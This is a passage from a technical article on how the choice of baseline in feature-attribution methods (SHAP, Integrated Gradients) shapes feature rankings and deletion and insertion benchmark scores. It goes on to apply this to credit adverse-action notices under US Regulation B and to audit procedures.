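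Two further algorithms keep sampling until they can confirm the top K. Testing repeatedly and stopping at the first success would produce too many false confirmations, so both correct for this. StableSHAP discards the samples for a pair of features after a failed test and draws new ones. Its highest error rates matched the limits of 10% and 20%. SPRT-SHAP keeps all its samples but requires stronger evidence. It made errors in at most 8% of runs, but in nine of ten settings it could not reliably confirm the order of the top five. These error rates cover only inputs for which an algorithm succeeded in at least 90% of runs, so they describe the easier cases.

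The tests assume the errors in different attributions are independent. KernelSHAP breaks this assumption because it uses the same samples for every feature. Goldwasser and Hooker acknowledge the problem, but KernelSHAP's error rates stayed within the limits too.

A test confirms a feature's rank only for the background distribution that the software samples from. If the analyst draws 100 background rows once and reuses them throughout, the standard errors don't include the noise from that draw. The confirmed ranking is then the one for those 100 rows, which may differ from the ranking for the whole population.

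The same tests can help show that the baseline changed the ranking for one person. Suppose income ranks above savings with one baseline and below it with another. If tests at the 5% level confirm both orders, the chance that at least one confirmation is false is at most about 10%, and the reversal very likely comes from the baseline. If either test fails, the two features may be too close to separate with that number of samples.

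### Crossing baselines with repeats

To measure the baseline effect across a whole ranking, an analyst can run each baseline several times on the same model and inputs, drawing new background rows and coalitions for each run. Three baselines with five runs each give 15 rankings per input. Agreement between rankings that share a baseline (30 pairs) shows how stable the ranking is despite noise. The other 75 pairs show how much rankings agree when the baseline changes as well.

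Suppose the average top-3 overlap between baselines is 0.65. If repeated runs with the same baseline overlap by only 0.70, changing the baseline adds little disagreement beyond the noise. If they overlap by 0.95, most of the disagreement comes from the baseline. A study with one run per baseline would report 0.65 in both cases.

Shuffling the baseline labels shows whether the difference between the two averages could be due to chance. Ten runs, five from each of two baselines, can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways. If the baseline had no effect, each division would be equally likely to show the largest difference between within-group and between-group agreement, so the true division would show it with probability 1/126, or about 0.8%.

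For a correlation, the analyst can also estimate what the agreement would be without noise. Suppose that each computed attribution is the true value plus an independent error. The errors add to the variation within each list but not, on average, to the covariance between the lists, so they pull the correlation towards zero. The correlation between repeats with the same baseline, called the *reliability*, measures how much of the variation is not noise. Dividing by the reliabilities undoes the effect:

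$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{r_{AA}\,r_{BB}}}$$

If rankings from baselines A and B have a correlation of 0.60, and the reliabilities are 0.90 and 0.85, the corrected value is

$$\frac{0.60}{\sqrt{0.90\times 0.85}} \approx 0.69$$

Noise accounts for about 0.09 of the distance between 0.60 and perfect agreement. The remaining 0.31 is the estimated effect of the baseline.

The correction is only approximate for ranks. A feature that wrongly moves up pushes another one down, so rank errors are not independent, and features whose scores are far from their neighbours' have almost no rank error. The corrected value can also exceed 1. With the same reliabilities, an observed correlation of 0.90 would become 1.03, which means only that the analyst has found no baseline effect. Top-k overlap has no equivalent formula, so the average overlaps within and between baselines should be reported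 together.

Averaging the attributions over repeated runs before ranking provides a check on the correction. If the formula holds, averaging five runs raises the reliabilities from 0.90 and 0.85 to about 0.98 and 0.97, and the observed correlation between the two averaged rankings should rise from 0.60 to about 0.67. If the correlation stays near 0.60, the correction overestimates the effect of noise.

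The formula also requires separate random draws for the two baselines. Using the same coalitions for both gives their attributions some of the same errors, which can make the rankings look more alike. Shared coalitions are still useful for estimating how much one feature's attribution changes between baselines, because the shared errors partly cancel in the difference and the estimate needs fewer runs.

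To support a claim about a type of model rather than one trained copy, the analyst also needs to retrain the model and run every baseline several times on each retrained copy. The dual-seed protocol varies one seed at a time, so it cannot show whether the effect of one source of variation depends on another. For example, a baseline might reorder features in only some of the retrained models.

Computing time is the main obstacle. One run on 9,000 people from the Give Me Some Credit dataset took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor. At that rate, running each of three baselines five times would take 15 days, but doing the same on a random sample of 300 people would take about 12 hours.

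## Deletion and insertion tests: scores that depend on a reference of their own

When two baselines produce different rankings, researchers most often use a deletion or insertion test to decide which ranking is better. The test changes the input one feature at a time, in ranked order, and records the model's output. The value that stands in for deleted or not-yet-inserted features is a second reference, and it can determine which ranking gets the better score.

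A deletion test overwrites an input's features with their replacement values one at a time, from highest-ranked to lowest, keeping earlier replacements in place and running the model after each one. The deletion score is the average of the model's outputs, or equivalently the area under the curve of output against the share of features removed. A low score is good, because removing the features that support the output should make it fall early.

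An insertion test starts from an input of only replacement values and restores the original values in the same order. Its score is also the average output, but a high score is good. For images, the output is usually the model's score for the class it originally predicted. Software handles the pixels in batches to save time.

### The best order for a linear model

In a linear model, replacing xᵢ with rᵢ lowers the output by cᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), whatever has happened to the other features. If u_j is the feature in position j of the ranking, the output after k steps is f(x) minus the first k of these amounts. Averaging over all d steps gives

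$$\text{Deletion} = f(x) - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}(d-j+1)\,c_{u_j}$$

The first feature deleted counts d times because it is missing at every step, and the last counts once. If a feature with a smaller c comes just before one with a larger c, swapping them lowers the score, so the lowest possible score comes from sorting the features by cᵢ from largest to smallest. Integrated Gradients with baseline r gives feature i exactly this value, cᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), as its attribution. For a linear model, then, no ranking can score better than the one whose attribution baseline equals the test's replacement value.

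In the six-feature example, ranking by signed attribution gives the order 2, 4, 1, 3, 6, 5 with the zero baseline and 3, 4, 6, 2, 5, 1 with baseline B. The table shows how the model's output changes from its starting value of 13.4 as a deletion test deletes the features in each order.

| Features removed | Zero-baseline order, zeros as replacement | B order, zeros as replacement | Zero-baseline order, B as replacement | B order, B as replacement |
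|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 11.4 | 13.1 | 11.8 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 6.4 | 12.5 | 11.2 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 18.1 | 10.7 |
| 4 | −2.0 | −0.6 | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| 5 | −3.0 | 2.4 | 16.0 | 12.4 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 4.17 | 15.70 | 12.42 |

Each order scores better when the replacement matches its own baseline. Lower scores are better, and the zero-baseline order scores 0.80 against the B order's 4.17 when zeros are the replacement, while the B order scores 12.42 against 15.70 when B is. Random orders would average 5.58 with zeros and 16.08 with B, so the worse order still beats chance in both cases, but only slightly with B.

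An insertion test cannot settle the matter. After k steps its output is f(r) plus the same k amounts, so for every order

$$\text{Deletion} + \text{Insertion} = f(x) + f(r)$$

A lower deletion score always means a higher insertion score. With zeros as the replacement, the insertion scores in the example are 12.60 for the zero-baseline order and 9.23 for the B order. With B as the replacement, they are 15.70 for the zero-baseline order and 18.98 for the B order.

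This result holds only when features are ranked by signed attribution. Ranking the attributions from B by absolute size puts features 1 and 5 first. Both have negative attributions, so replacing them with B's values raises the output from 13.4 to 21.0. The deletion score for this order is 19.08, worse than the random average, even though the baseline matches the replacement. An analyst who runs a deletion test on an absolute ranking may reject the ranking only because some of its top features lower the output.

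The formula also shows that a full-length deletion score is a weak test of the top of the list. With 100 features, the tenth-ranked feature still counts 91% as much as the first, so swapping them changes the score by only 9% of the difference between their effects. For someone who reads only the top five features, the curve after five steps is a better measure.

### A blind spot that the test shares with the baseline

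A deletion test can miss an omission in the ranking if it replaces removed pixels with the attribution baseline's value. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives no attribution to the black parts of the killer whale. If the test also replaces removed pixels with black, those parts stay the same, so ranking them last does not worsen the score. A grey replacement could reveal the omission if the network uses those pixels.

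The match is exact only for linear models. For the function x₁x₂ + 0.8x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), with zeros as the replacement, the zero baseline ranks x₃ first, while the baseline (0, 1, 0) gives the order x₁, x₃, x₂.

| Order | Deletion outputs | Deletion score | Insertion outputs | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 1.0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.8, 0.8, 1.8 | 1.13 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.27 | 0, 0.8, 1.8 | 0.87 |

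The second order, whose baseline does not match the replacement, scores better on the deletion test because removing x₁ alone eliminates the whole product. The first order scores better on the insertion test because restoring x₁ has no effect until x₂ is also restored. Interactions can therefore make the two tests disagree even when they use the same replacement value.

### Eleven replacement values

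In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using the image classifier ResNet50. They kept each method at its default settings and changed only what the test put in place of the removed pixels, which they call the baseline. They ranked the methods rather than features, but researchers use such rankings to decide which feature ranking to trust.

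The 11 replacement values were:

- zero, the dataset's mean colour, its median colour, the mean colour of the image itself, or a random colour;
- uniform or normal noise;
- the removed pixels shuffled across the whole image or within a small area;
- the image with either the strength or the position of its wave components scrambled.

The ranking of the methods under the deletion test depended heavily on the replacement value. The same was true for a vision transformer, which the researchers tested with nine values. An author may therefore be able to make a preferred method rank first by choosing the replacement value. Insertion rankings were much steadier for ResNet50 but less so for the transformer.

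A linear model's average output under random replacement depends only on the replacement's mean, so zeros and normal noise centred on zero would give the same expected scores. If the two produce different rankings on a real network, the difference must come from sampling error or from the network's nonlinear response to the noise's texture, which a flat colour lacks.

Picard and colleagues also prove two results about linear models. The first is that, when zeros replace the deleted features, four methods reach the lowest possible deletion score: Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline, gradient times input, occlusion (which blanks one feature at a time) and RISE (which averages the output over random masks). All four order the features by wᵢxᵢ, as the matching result requires.

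The second result concerns a replacement that adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to the original value. The paper claims that the lowest deletion score comes from ordering features by weight, from the largest down, as plain gradients do. The claim has the sign wrong, and this order gives the highest expected score of any. The noise raises each feature by ½ on average, so removing feature i raises the output by wᵢ/2 on average, and a ranking has to begin with the most negative weight to keep the output low. In the six-feature example, the plain-gradient order has an expected score of 17.48, and its reverse has 14.28.

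The claim would hold for noise between −1 and 0. With noise centred on zero, every order would have the same expected score. The error doesn't undermine the paper's broader point, because the best order under this noise still differs from the best order under zeros.

### Why insertion rankings were steadier

Picard and colleagues argue that the insertion test's steadier rankings are not a reason to prefer it. They measured how unusual each altered image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation, rather than in raw pixels. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from images close to the training data.

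Both tests run between the untouched image and a fully replaced one, so the contrast depends on where the output is high. The output is high at the start of a deletion test, when most of the image is intact, but in an insertion test with a good ranking it rises after a few steps, when most of the image is still missing. According to the paper, the best insertion scores go to methods that bring the image back to something familiar in the fewest steps. The same methods may do this well for many replacement values, which would explain the stable order without showing that it is correct.

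This argument counts against insertion more clearly than it supports deletion. Most of the area under a curve can come from the early steps even when the differences between methods arise later. Suppose two deletion curves fall together from 10 to 2 while the image is still familiar, and then one stays at 2 while the other drops to 0. The difference in area comes entirely from heavily altered images, even though most of the area under each curve may come from familiar ones.

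*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out that Integrated Gradients and expected gradients use unfamiliar images, as deletion tests do. Anyone who rejects deletion tests for this reason also has to explain why the attributions are acceptable.

### A replacement value fitted to the model

A good replacement value should remove the information in a pixel while keeping the image close to the training data. Picard and colleagues found that the standard values that lowered the network's class scores most also moved the image furthest from the training data. Images made up entirely of replacement values were rarely neutral. The network confidently predicted a class for most of the eight that the researchers tested.

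Filling the deleted region with a generative model keeps the image familiar but can restore the evidence the test removed. The paper's example is a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct attribution map highlights the snow, the test removes it, and the generator paints in more snow. In another example, the selected pixels were random in one map and formed a structured pattern in the other. The generator rebuilt the same content for both, so the deletion scores were identical.

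The researchers' own solution is to compute an image that contains no information for the particular network. An image can be described as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude and a phase (its position). They fix the magnitudes m at the dataset's average, which keeps the image fairly natural, and search for phases φ that minimise the activity in the network's second-to-last layer:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\,\bigl\lVert f_\ell\bigl(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(m\,e^{i\varphi})\bigr)\bigr\rVert^2$$

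Here 𝓕⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image, and f_ℓ is the network up to that layer. If the search brings the activity to zero, the class scores depend only on the constant terms of the last layer.

This replacement removed more information than the standard ones while staying closer to the training data. It is a sensible candidate, but it doesn't make the test neutral. The constant terms can still favour some classes, and the researchers acknowledge that the search may not find the best image. The images they generated for nine networks also looked very different, so what counts as "absent" depends on the network.

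As with optimised baselines, different images can meet the same definition. In the six-feature example, the values (1.5, 0, 0, 0, 3, 0) and all zeros both give an output of 0. With all zeros, the best deletion order is 2, 4, 1, 3, 6, 5. With the other values, features 1 and 5 swap places, so feature 5 moves from last to third. If someone used the fitted image as an attribution baseline, a test that uses the same image as its replacement could also favour that baseline.

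### Subtracting one score from the other

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) proposed a different remedy in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*. By Picard and colleagues' account, they found that the order of six attribution methods varied with the replacement value, and that a symmetric score made it more stable:

$$\text{SRG} = \text{Insertion} - \text{Deletion}$$

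A higher symmetric relevance gain (SRG) is better. Removing the least important features first produces the same images as an insertion test, but in reverse order, so SRG measures how much the result depends on whether the test starts with the most or the least important features.

Picard and colleagues computed the symmetric score for 12 methods and 10 replacement values on ResNet50. They report that the ranking of the methods was as unstable as under the separate tests. They attribute the different result in the earlier work to its replacements, none of which removed much information. If they are right, the score may be stable among replacements that remove little information but not across a wider range.

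For a linear model, subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score cannot help. The two scores always add up to f(x) + f(r), so the symmetric score is f(x) + f(r) − 2 × Deletion, which ranks the orders exactly as the deletion score does. In the six-feature example, the zero-baseline order scores higher with zeros as the replacement (11.80 to 5.07) and lower with B (0 to 6.57).

The subtraction cancels the distortion from altered images, a common argument for using it, if that distortion depends only on how many pixels the test has replaced. But such a distortion adds the same amount to every method's deletion score, so it doesn't change their order anyway. The subtraction is more useful where deletion and insertion disagree, because it combines the two results into one number. For x₁x₂ + 0.8x₃, that number is 0.8 for the zero-baseline order and 0.6 for the other.

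### Tests that vary the attribution baseline

The experiments so far held the attribution methods fixed and varied the replacement. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* varies both the attribution baseline and the replacement, so it comes closer to testing the match between them. For 1,000 correctly classified photographs, it ranked the pixels using several baselines, then replaced the top-ranked ones with either a mean value or a blurred version of themselves.

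Baselines drawn from the training data and from uniform noise did better than most others. The blurred baseline also did well, especially when the test removed pixels by blurring them, as the linear result would predict. The article leaves to future work the question of whether uniform baselines would likewise do better in a test that uses uniform noise.

The training-data baseline's success is partly predictable too. Training images average out to something close to the mean image, so expected gradients should suit a test that fills in the mean. But this baseline also did well when the replacement was blur, which suggests a more general advantage. The test by Haug and colleagues would also favour mean-like baselines, because it uses random noise centred on each feature's mean.

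A second test in the article replaced a box of pixels around the centre of mass of each attribution map, because neighbouring pixels reveal much of what a single removed pixel contained. All the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than random maps. This is probably because the main object in a photograph is usually in the middle, where the centre of mass of a random map also falls. Baselines can therefore score about the same because a test is too crude to detect a difference between them.

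A full comparison would test every attribution baseline with every replacement value. If each baseline scored best only when the replacement value matched it, the test would have measured little more than that match. There would be stronger evidence for a baseline that also scored best with other replacement values.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that the attribution baseline can also change the ranking of methods. It compares ordinary Integrated Gradients with two methods that follow a different path from the baseline to the image. Guided Integrated Gradients moves the pixels with the smallest gradients first. The paper's own method, Spectral Integrated Gradients, splits the difference between image and baseline into patterns and adds the largest ones first, so broad shapes appear before fine detail. The table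 gives the insertion score minus the deletion score for ResNet18 on 500 ImageNet photographs.

| Attribution baseline | Integrated Gradients | Guided | Spectral | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.156 | 0.254 | 0.345 | Spectral, Guided, Integrated |
| Mean colour | 0.272 | 0.332 | 0.325 | Guided, Spectral, Integrated |
| Blurred image | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.314 | Spectral, Integrated, Guided |

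Each baseline ranks the methods in a different order. Kim and colleagues correctly emphasise that their method has the highest average score and varies least, but its lead over Integrated Gradients shrinks from 0.19 with zeros to 0.01 with a blurred baseline. The table gives no error ranges, so the smaller gaps may not be reliable. Switching ordinary Integrated Gradients from zeros to a blurred image almost doubled its score, a larger gain than keeping the zero baseline and switching to Guided Integrated Gradients.

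In the paper's main comparison, most methods start from a black image, but Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a blurred one. On ImageNet with ResNet18, it scores 0.312 and ordinary Integrated Gradients scores 0.159. Switching the ordinary method to a blurred baseline raises its score to about 0.304, so the baseline could account for nearly all of the gap. This comparison is approximate because the blurring may differ, but it illustrates why Mamalakis and colleagues warn against comparing methods that use different baselines.

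In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) tested 12 baselines on two image classifiers, the transformer EVA-02 and the convolutional network ResNet101. They varied the baseline only for their own method. Besides insertion and deletion, they used an accuracy curve, which restores pixels to a blurred image and tracks how quickly the classifier becomes accurate. The table shows results for five of the baselines on EVA-02.

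| Attribution baseline | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Accuracy curve (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.591 | 0.537 | 0.891 |
| Ones | 0.587 | 0.537 | 0.892 |
| Uniform noise | 0.618 | 0.549 | 0.902 |
| Blurred image | 0.580 | 0.564 | 0.911 |
| Pixels shuffled within small windows | 0.549 | 0.659 | 0.913 |

The window-shuffled and blurred baselines came last and second to last of the 12 on both insertion and deletion, but first and second on the accuracy curve. That curve starts from a blurred image, and shuffling within small windows preserves local average colours much as blurring does. This looks like the matching effect again, but it didn't recur on ResNet101, where an all-ones baseline came first on all three measures and the blurred one came fifth on the accuracy curve. Uniform noise had the best insertion score on EVA-02 but was well behind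 the constant colours on ResNet101.

The constant baselines all scored about the same, which Myana and colleagues take as a sign that their method doesn't depend critically on black. This is partly a result of its design. At each point on the path, the method divides the change in output among the pixels using weights computed from their squared gradients:

$$\text{weight}_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)}$$

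The constant τ controls how concentrated the weights are. The weights don't include the distance xᵢ − x′ᵢ, through which the baseline can directly reorder features in Integrated Gradients. In a linear model, the gradients are the same everywhere, so the absolute ranking follows the size of the model's weights wᵢ for any baseline whose output differs from the input's. The stability of this method's scores is therefore weak evidence about the stability of Integrated Gradients.

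Myana and colleagues also argue that their comparisons with other methods hold because all the methods share one baseline. A shared baseline makes the comparison fair for that baseline, but the result may not hold for another. In Kim and colleagues' table, the three methods shared a baseline in every row, and their order still changed from row to row.

### Retraining the model after removal

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) proposed a test that addresses the problem of unfamiliar images. The experimenter removes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new model on the altered images, and measures how far its accuracy falls. The new model has seen the replacement value throughout training, so grey patches are no longer likely to lower its accuracy just by being unfamiliar. Kim and colleagues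 ran this test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When they replaced the half of the pixels that their method ranked highest with mean values, accuracy fell to about 30%, lower than for any other method they tried.

Retraining can make the replacement value irrelevant if the experimenter removes the same features from every record, as with a global ranking of tabular features. Each removed column then becomes a constant, which carries no information whether it is 0 or 100. With images, each photograph loses different pixels, so the positions of the replaced pixels can carry information. For example, if an attribution map highlights a bird and the experimenter paints those pixels grey, a retrained network can learn to recognise the bird's grey silhouette.

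This leakage also affects ordinary deletion tests. Kim and colleagues therefore also used ROAD, which fills in the removed pixels in a way designed to hide the mask's shape. Their method did best on all three networks they tested. But ROAD uses only one rule for filling in pixels, so it doesn't show whether another rule would give the same order.

The more basic limitation, as in the particle search, is that the new model may rely on different features from the original. In an example from *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, the original model uses only one of two highly correlated features. After the experimenter removes that feature, the new model uses the other and is almost as accurate, so a correct ranking appears to be wrong.

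The test can give a wrong ranking a better score than the correct one. Suppose features a and b are identical, c is independent and less informative, and the original model uses a and c but ignores b. The correct top two are a and c. Removing them leaves b, which gives the new model all the information a contained. If a ranking wrongly puts a and b on top, removing them leaves only c, so accuracy falls further and that ranking gets the better score.

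## Audits and adverse-decision notices: what a ranked list can support

A deletion or insertion test needs its own reference, so a lender or an auditor cannot use one to decide which baseline is right. They have to choose the baseline based on the purpose of the list. US credit law is a useful example because it requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, and its official commentary suggests whom to compare the applicant with.

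*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces the requirement that lenders explain adverse decisions to the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the paper, the requirement is meant to discourage lenders from discriminating and to help applicants correct errors or improve their next application.

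### Two comparison groups in the US rules

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act. Under the commentary's section on refusals, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender gives must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a credit score may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal.

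The commentary gives two examples of how a lender can find the principal reasons. The lender can identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum passing score. Or it can use the average for all applicants instead. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of either example.

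These two groups are background distributions. A traditional scorecard adds up separate points for each factor, so the applicant's shortfall on a factor is the group's average points for that factor minus the applicant's own. Because the scorecard is additive, this shortfall is the negative of the factor's Shapley value against that group. Both examples therefore rank factors by signed attribution, starting with the largest loss of points.

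They can give different reasons, as in this invented case of an applicant who scores 180 when the pass mark is 200:

| Factor | Applicant | Near-passing average | Shortfall | All-applicant average | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 50 | 54 | 4 | 72 | 22 |
| Credit use | 30 | 44 | 14 | 46 | 16 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 28 | 3 | 43 | 18 |
| Recent credit applications | 35 | 46 | 11 | 47 | 12 |
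| Income | 40 | 31 | −9 | 34 | −6 |
| Total | 180 | 203 | 23 | 242 | 62 |

A lender that gives two reasons would name credit use and recent applications if the baseline is the near-passing group, but payment history and length of credit history if the baseline is all applicants. The applicant could act on the first pair within months by paying down a card and not applying for more credit, but building a longer credit history takes years.

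If each list named four reasons, both would contain the same factors, because only four factors have a shortfall. The commentary doesn't specify how many reasons to give, but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. In a model with dozens of factors, even lists of four could differ.

The applicant may also be unable to tell which comparison the lender made. The commentary lets a lender write "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant, so a notice can omit both the direction and the comparison group.

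These rules still applied in 2026, despite other changes. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the CFPB withdrew its 2022 circulars on complex algorithms in 2025, but this did not affect the duty to give reasons or the commentary on it. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that, effective July 21, 2026, the CFPB removed the test for disparate impact, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special-purpose credit programmes. Lenders have a strong incentive to follow the commentary because good-faith compliance protects them from civil liability under the Act, according to the CFPB's *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*.

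### Room for choice within the rules

Many machine-learning models do not produce separate points for each factor, so a lender needs a way to divide the difference in score among the factors. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), by researchers at Wells Fargo, proposes one. As Shanklin and colleagues describe it, the procedure groups related features, such as several measures of credit history, into factors that a lender can explain. It then calculates Shapley values against the profile of an approved applicant and gives the factors with the largest contributions as the reasons.

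The procedure works with any approved profile, and the Wells Fargo paper does not settle on one. It says a common practice is to set the features at or near their maximum values, but suggests that a percentile such as the median would be more reasonable. It also warns that using a different reference for each declined loan may be hard to explain to customers.

Comparing a loan applicant with a "perfect candidate" can produce odd reasons for a refusal, although Geada and colleagues like the idea because people without technical training can easily understand it. Suppose the maximum points in the invented case are 90, 60, 75, 50 and 60, in the order of the table. The applicant's shortfalls are then 40, 30, 50, 15 and 20. Length of credit history ranks first, and income replaces recent applications among the top four. The notice would give income as a reason for the refusal, even though the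 applicant earned more points for income than the average in either of the commentary's groups. A lender would have to argue that this list is substantially similar to one of the other two.

Even with near-passing applicants as the baseline, the choice of comparison group can change which feature ranks first. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* reports a simulated applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available revolving credit. When this applicant was compared with a broad sample of near-passing applicants, delinquency contributed most to the gap in score. When the same model was used to compare the applicant with passing applicants who had more similar delinquency histories and used 27% of their credit on average, revolving credit use contributed most.

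The study also points out that a large contribution from a group of features doesn't show which of those features the notice should name. A revolving credit group could rank first because the balance is high, the limit is low or the applicant is using too much of the available credit.

### Claims that survive a change of baseline

In the invented case, credit use, payment history and length of credit history each rank first in one of the three comparisons. Any of them can be called "the most important factor" only if the claim names the comparison. But credit use and payment history rank in the top three in all three comparisons, and an auditor who chose those comparisons beforehand could report that as a finding.

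| Claim | Does the ranking support it? |
|---|---|
| "Compared with near-passing applicants, credit use cost this applicant the most points" | Yes, for that group |
| "Credit use is in the top three under every baseline stated in advance" | Yes, for those baselines |
| "The model uses this feature" | Yes, if the method gives unused features zero and the attribution is reliably non-zero |
| "Credit use is the most important feature" | No, because the claim names no comparison |
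| "One more unit of this feature would change the output by its attribution" | No |
| "This sensitive feature does not matter, because it ranks low" | No |

The claims that pass also require the ranking to be stable across repeated runs, and instability is a concern for credit models. Claims that name a comparison are narrow, but they match what a declined applicant usually wants to know. If someone asks why they were refused when others were accepted, the answer should compare them with the accepted applicants.

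Sarpong and Commey found claims in published applied work that an attribution is the effect of one more unit of a feature, and claims that a feature caused a prediction. In a linear model, a feature with a weight of 0.5 that is 10 units above its baseline value has an attribution of 5, but one more unit changes the output by only 0.5. Neither number measures how a change in a person's circumstances would affect their chance of repaying.

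A list of reasons can be ambiguous even when the baseline is known. Shanklin and colleagues point out that selecting a set of features could mean that the prediction depends on them, or that they are enough to support it. In the invented case, replacing the applicant's payment history and length of credit history with the averages for all applicants raises the total from 180 to 220, a pass, so the refusal depended on those two factors in this comparison. But they are not enough to cause a refusal, because an average applicant with the same two weaknesses would score 202 and pass.

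The two reasons from the near-passing comparison, credit use and recent applications, meet both conditions. Replacing the applicant's values for these features raises the applicant's total to 205, and giving the applicant's original values to the average near-passing applicant lowers that person's total from 203 to 178. An auditor should therefore state which claim a list is meant to support before testing the list.

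### Why a low rank does not clear a sensitive feature

A feature can have a low global rank because it affects few people, even if it affects them severely. Suppose a model predicts the log-odds of approval and subtracts 1 for members of a group that makes up 10% of applicants. With all applicants as the background, the group feature has an attribution of −0.9 for members and +0.1 for everyone else. Its average absolute attribution is

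$$0.1\times 0.9 + 0.9\times 0.1 = 0.18$$

If ten other features average 0.3 each, the group feature ranks last. Yet it lowers the chance of approval to 27% for a group member who would otherwise have a 50% chance.

Local rankings can mislead too, because a small attribution may be enough to change the decision. If an applicant scores 199 and the pass mark is 200, a two-point shortfall on one feature could be enough to fail them, even if that feature ranks last. The ranking only compares features with one another, so it doesn't show how far the applicant is from the pass mark.

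Often the sensitive feature isn't in the model at all. Regulation B doesn't allow a scoring system to use race, sex or any other prohibited basis as a variable, except that a properly validated system may use age if it doesn't count an elderly applicant's age against them. Race should therefore be missing from every list of reasons, even if the model uses features closely correlated with it. If ten such features have attributions of 0.1 each, they all rank below a single feature with 0.3, although together they contribute 1.0.

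Overlapping features can disappear from some rankings, as "dull" and "boring" did in the film-review example. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* gives a credit example with two identical indicators of a delinquency. A method that measures only what each feature adds to the rest gives both a score of zero, so someone who read the two scores separately would conclude that the delinquency did not matter.

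Someone could also deliberately conceal a model's discrimination. Sarpong and Commey describe research showing that a model can discriminate against real applicants while its LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless. An auditor who has only the explanations cannot rule this out.

### What direct intervention adds

An auditor can test more directly whether a model uses a feature by changing that feature, keeping everything else the same and running the model again. In the example with the minority group, the auditor would switch the group feature for every applicant and count how many decisions changed. A changed output proves that the model uses the feature, whatever its rank. The test also measures the effect in terms that matter to the applicant, such as a 23-point fall in the chance of approval.

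The auditor still has to choose the new value. A yes-or-no feature has only one alternative, but for income the result may depend on whether the auditor adds 1,000 or 50,000. Trying several values shows where the decision changes.

Changing one feature at a time can also miss features whose effects overlap. If a model refuses anyone with either of two warning flags, an applicant with both will still be refused after one is removed. This test measures only the part of the Shapley average in which every other feature already has the applicant's value. Auditors should therefore also change related features together.

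Some features have to change together for the input to make sense. In a revolving account, the share of the limit in use is the balance divided by the limit, so changing only the balance would describe an impossible account. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* therefore replaces all three features as a block, but it does not check whether values from different blocks are plausible together.

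Intervention can't detect discrimination through correlated features if the sensitive feature is not an input. To detect it, an auditor would have to compare decisions for real groups of applicants and then investigate the features that separate them. Regulation B has had no disparate-impact test since July 2026, but it still bars lenders from treating applicants differently on a prohibited basis, even unintentionally.

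### Who chooses the background data

Whoever runs the software often chooses the baseline. Geada and colleagues note that SHAP tutorials commonly use the first 100 rows of the training data, which are as arbitrary as 100 random rows.

A lender that runs the software itself has an interest in the result. Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ambiguity in explanations can let providers choose explanations that are hard to contest. The ranking depends on the background data, so an audited party that chooses this data can make a sensitive feature look less important.

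An auditor who receives only the finished rankings cannot check how much they depend on the baseline. At a minimum, the auditor needs the background rows and the rule used to select them. An auditor with access to the model can also repeat the analysis against other background groups.

### From a reporting checklist to an audit procedure

Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist sets out what a study should disclose about its attributions:

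| Part | What to report |
|---|---|
| The question | The model and the output explained; what counts as a feature and any changes made for display; the baseline or background distribution |
| The method | How the method represents absent features; the path or the sampling of coalitions; which axioms hold; the number of samples or steps, the random seeds and the uncertainty |
| The evidence | Checks that attributions change when the model or its training labels are randomised; a measure of faithfulness and one of stability; known ways in which the method fails in this setting |

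The ten items in the checklist are enough for another researcher to reproduce a ranking and understand what it compares. But researchers could complete all ten with one baseline and never notice that another baseline gives a different list. The faithfulness measure may not reveal this either, because the checklist allows deletion and insertion scores.

An audit can build on the checklist by adding a planned comparison:

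1. Write down the claim to test and choose the baselines that bear on it, with a reason for each, before seeing any rankings.
2. Fix the length of the list, the grouping of features, the use of signs and the amount of disagreement that will count as a problem.
3. Run every baseline several times on the same model and the same people, with new random samples each time.
4. Report the overlap between baselines next to the overlap expected by chance and the overlap between repeats.
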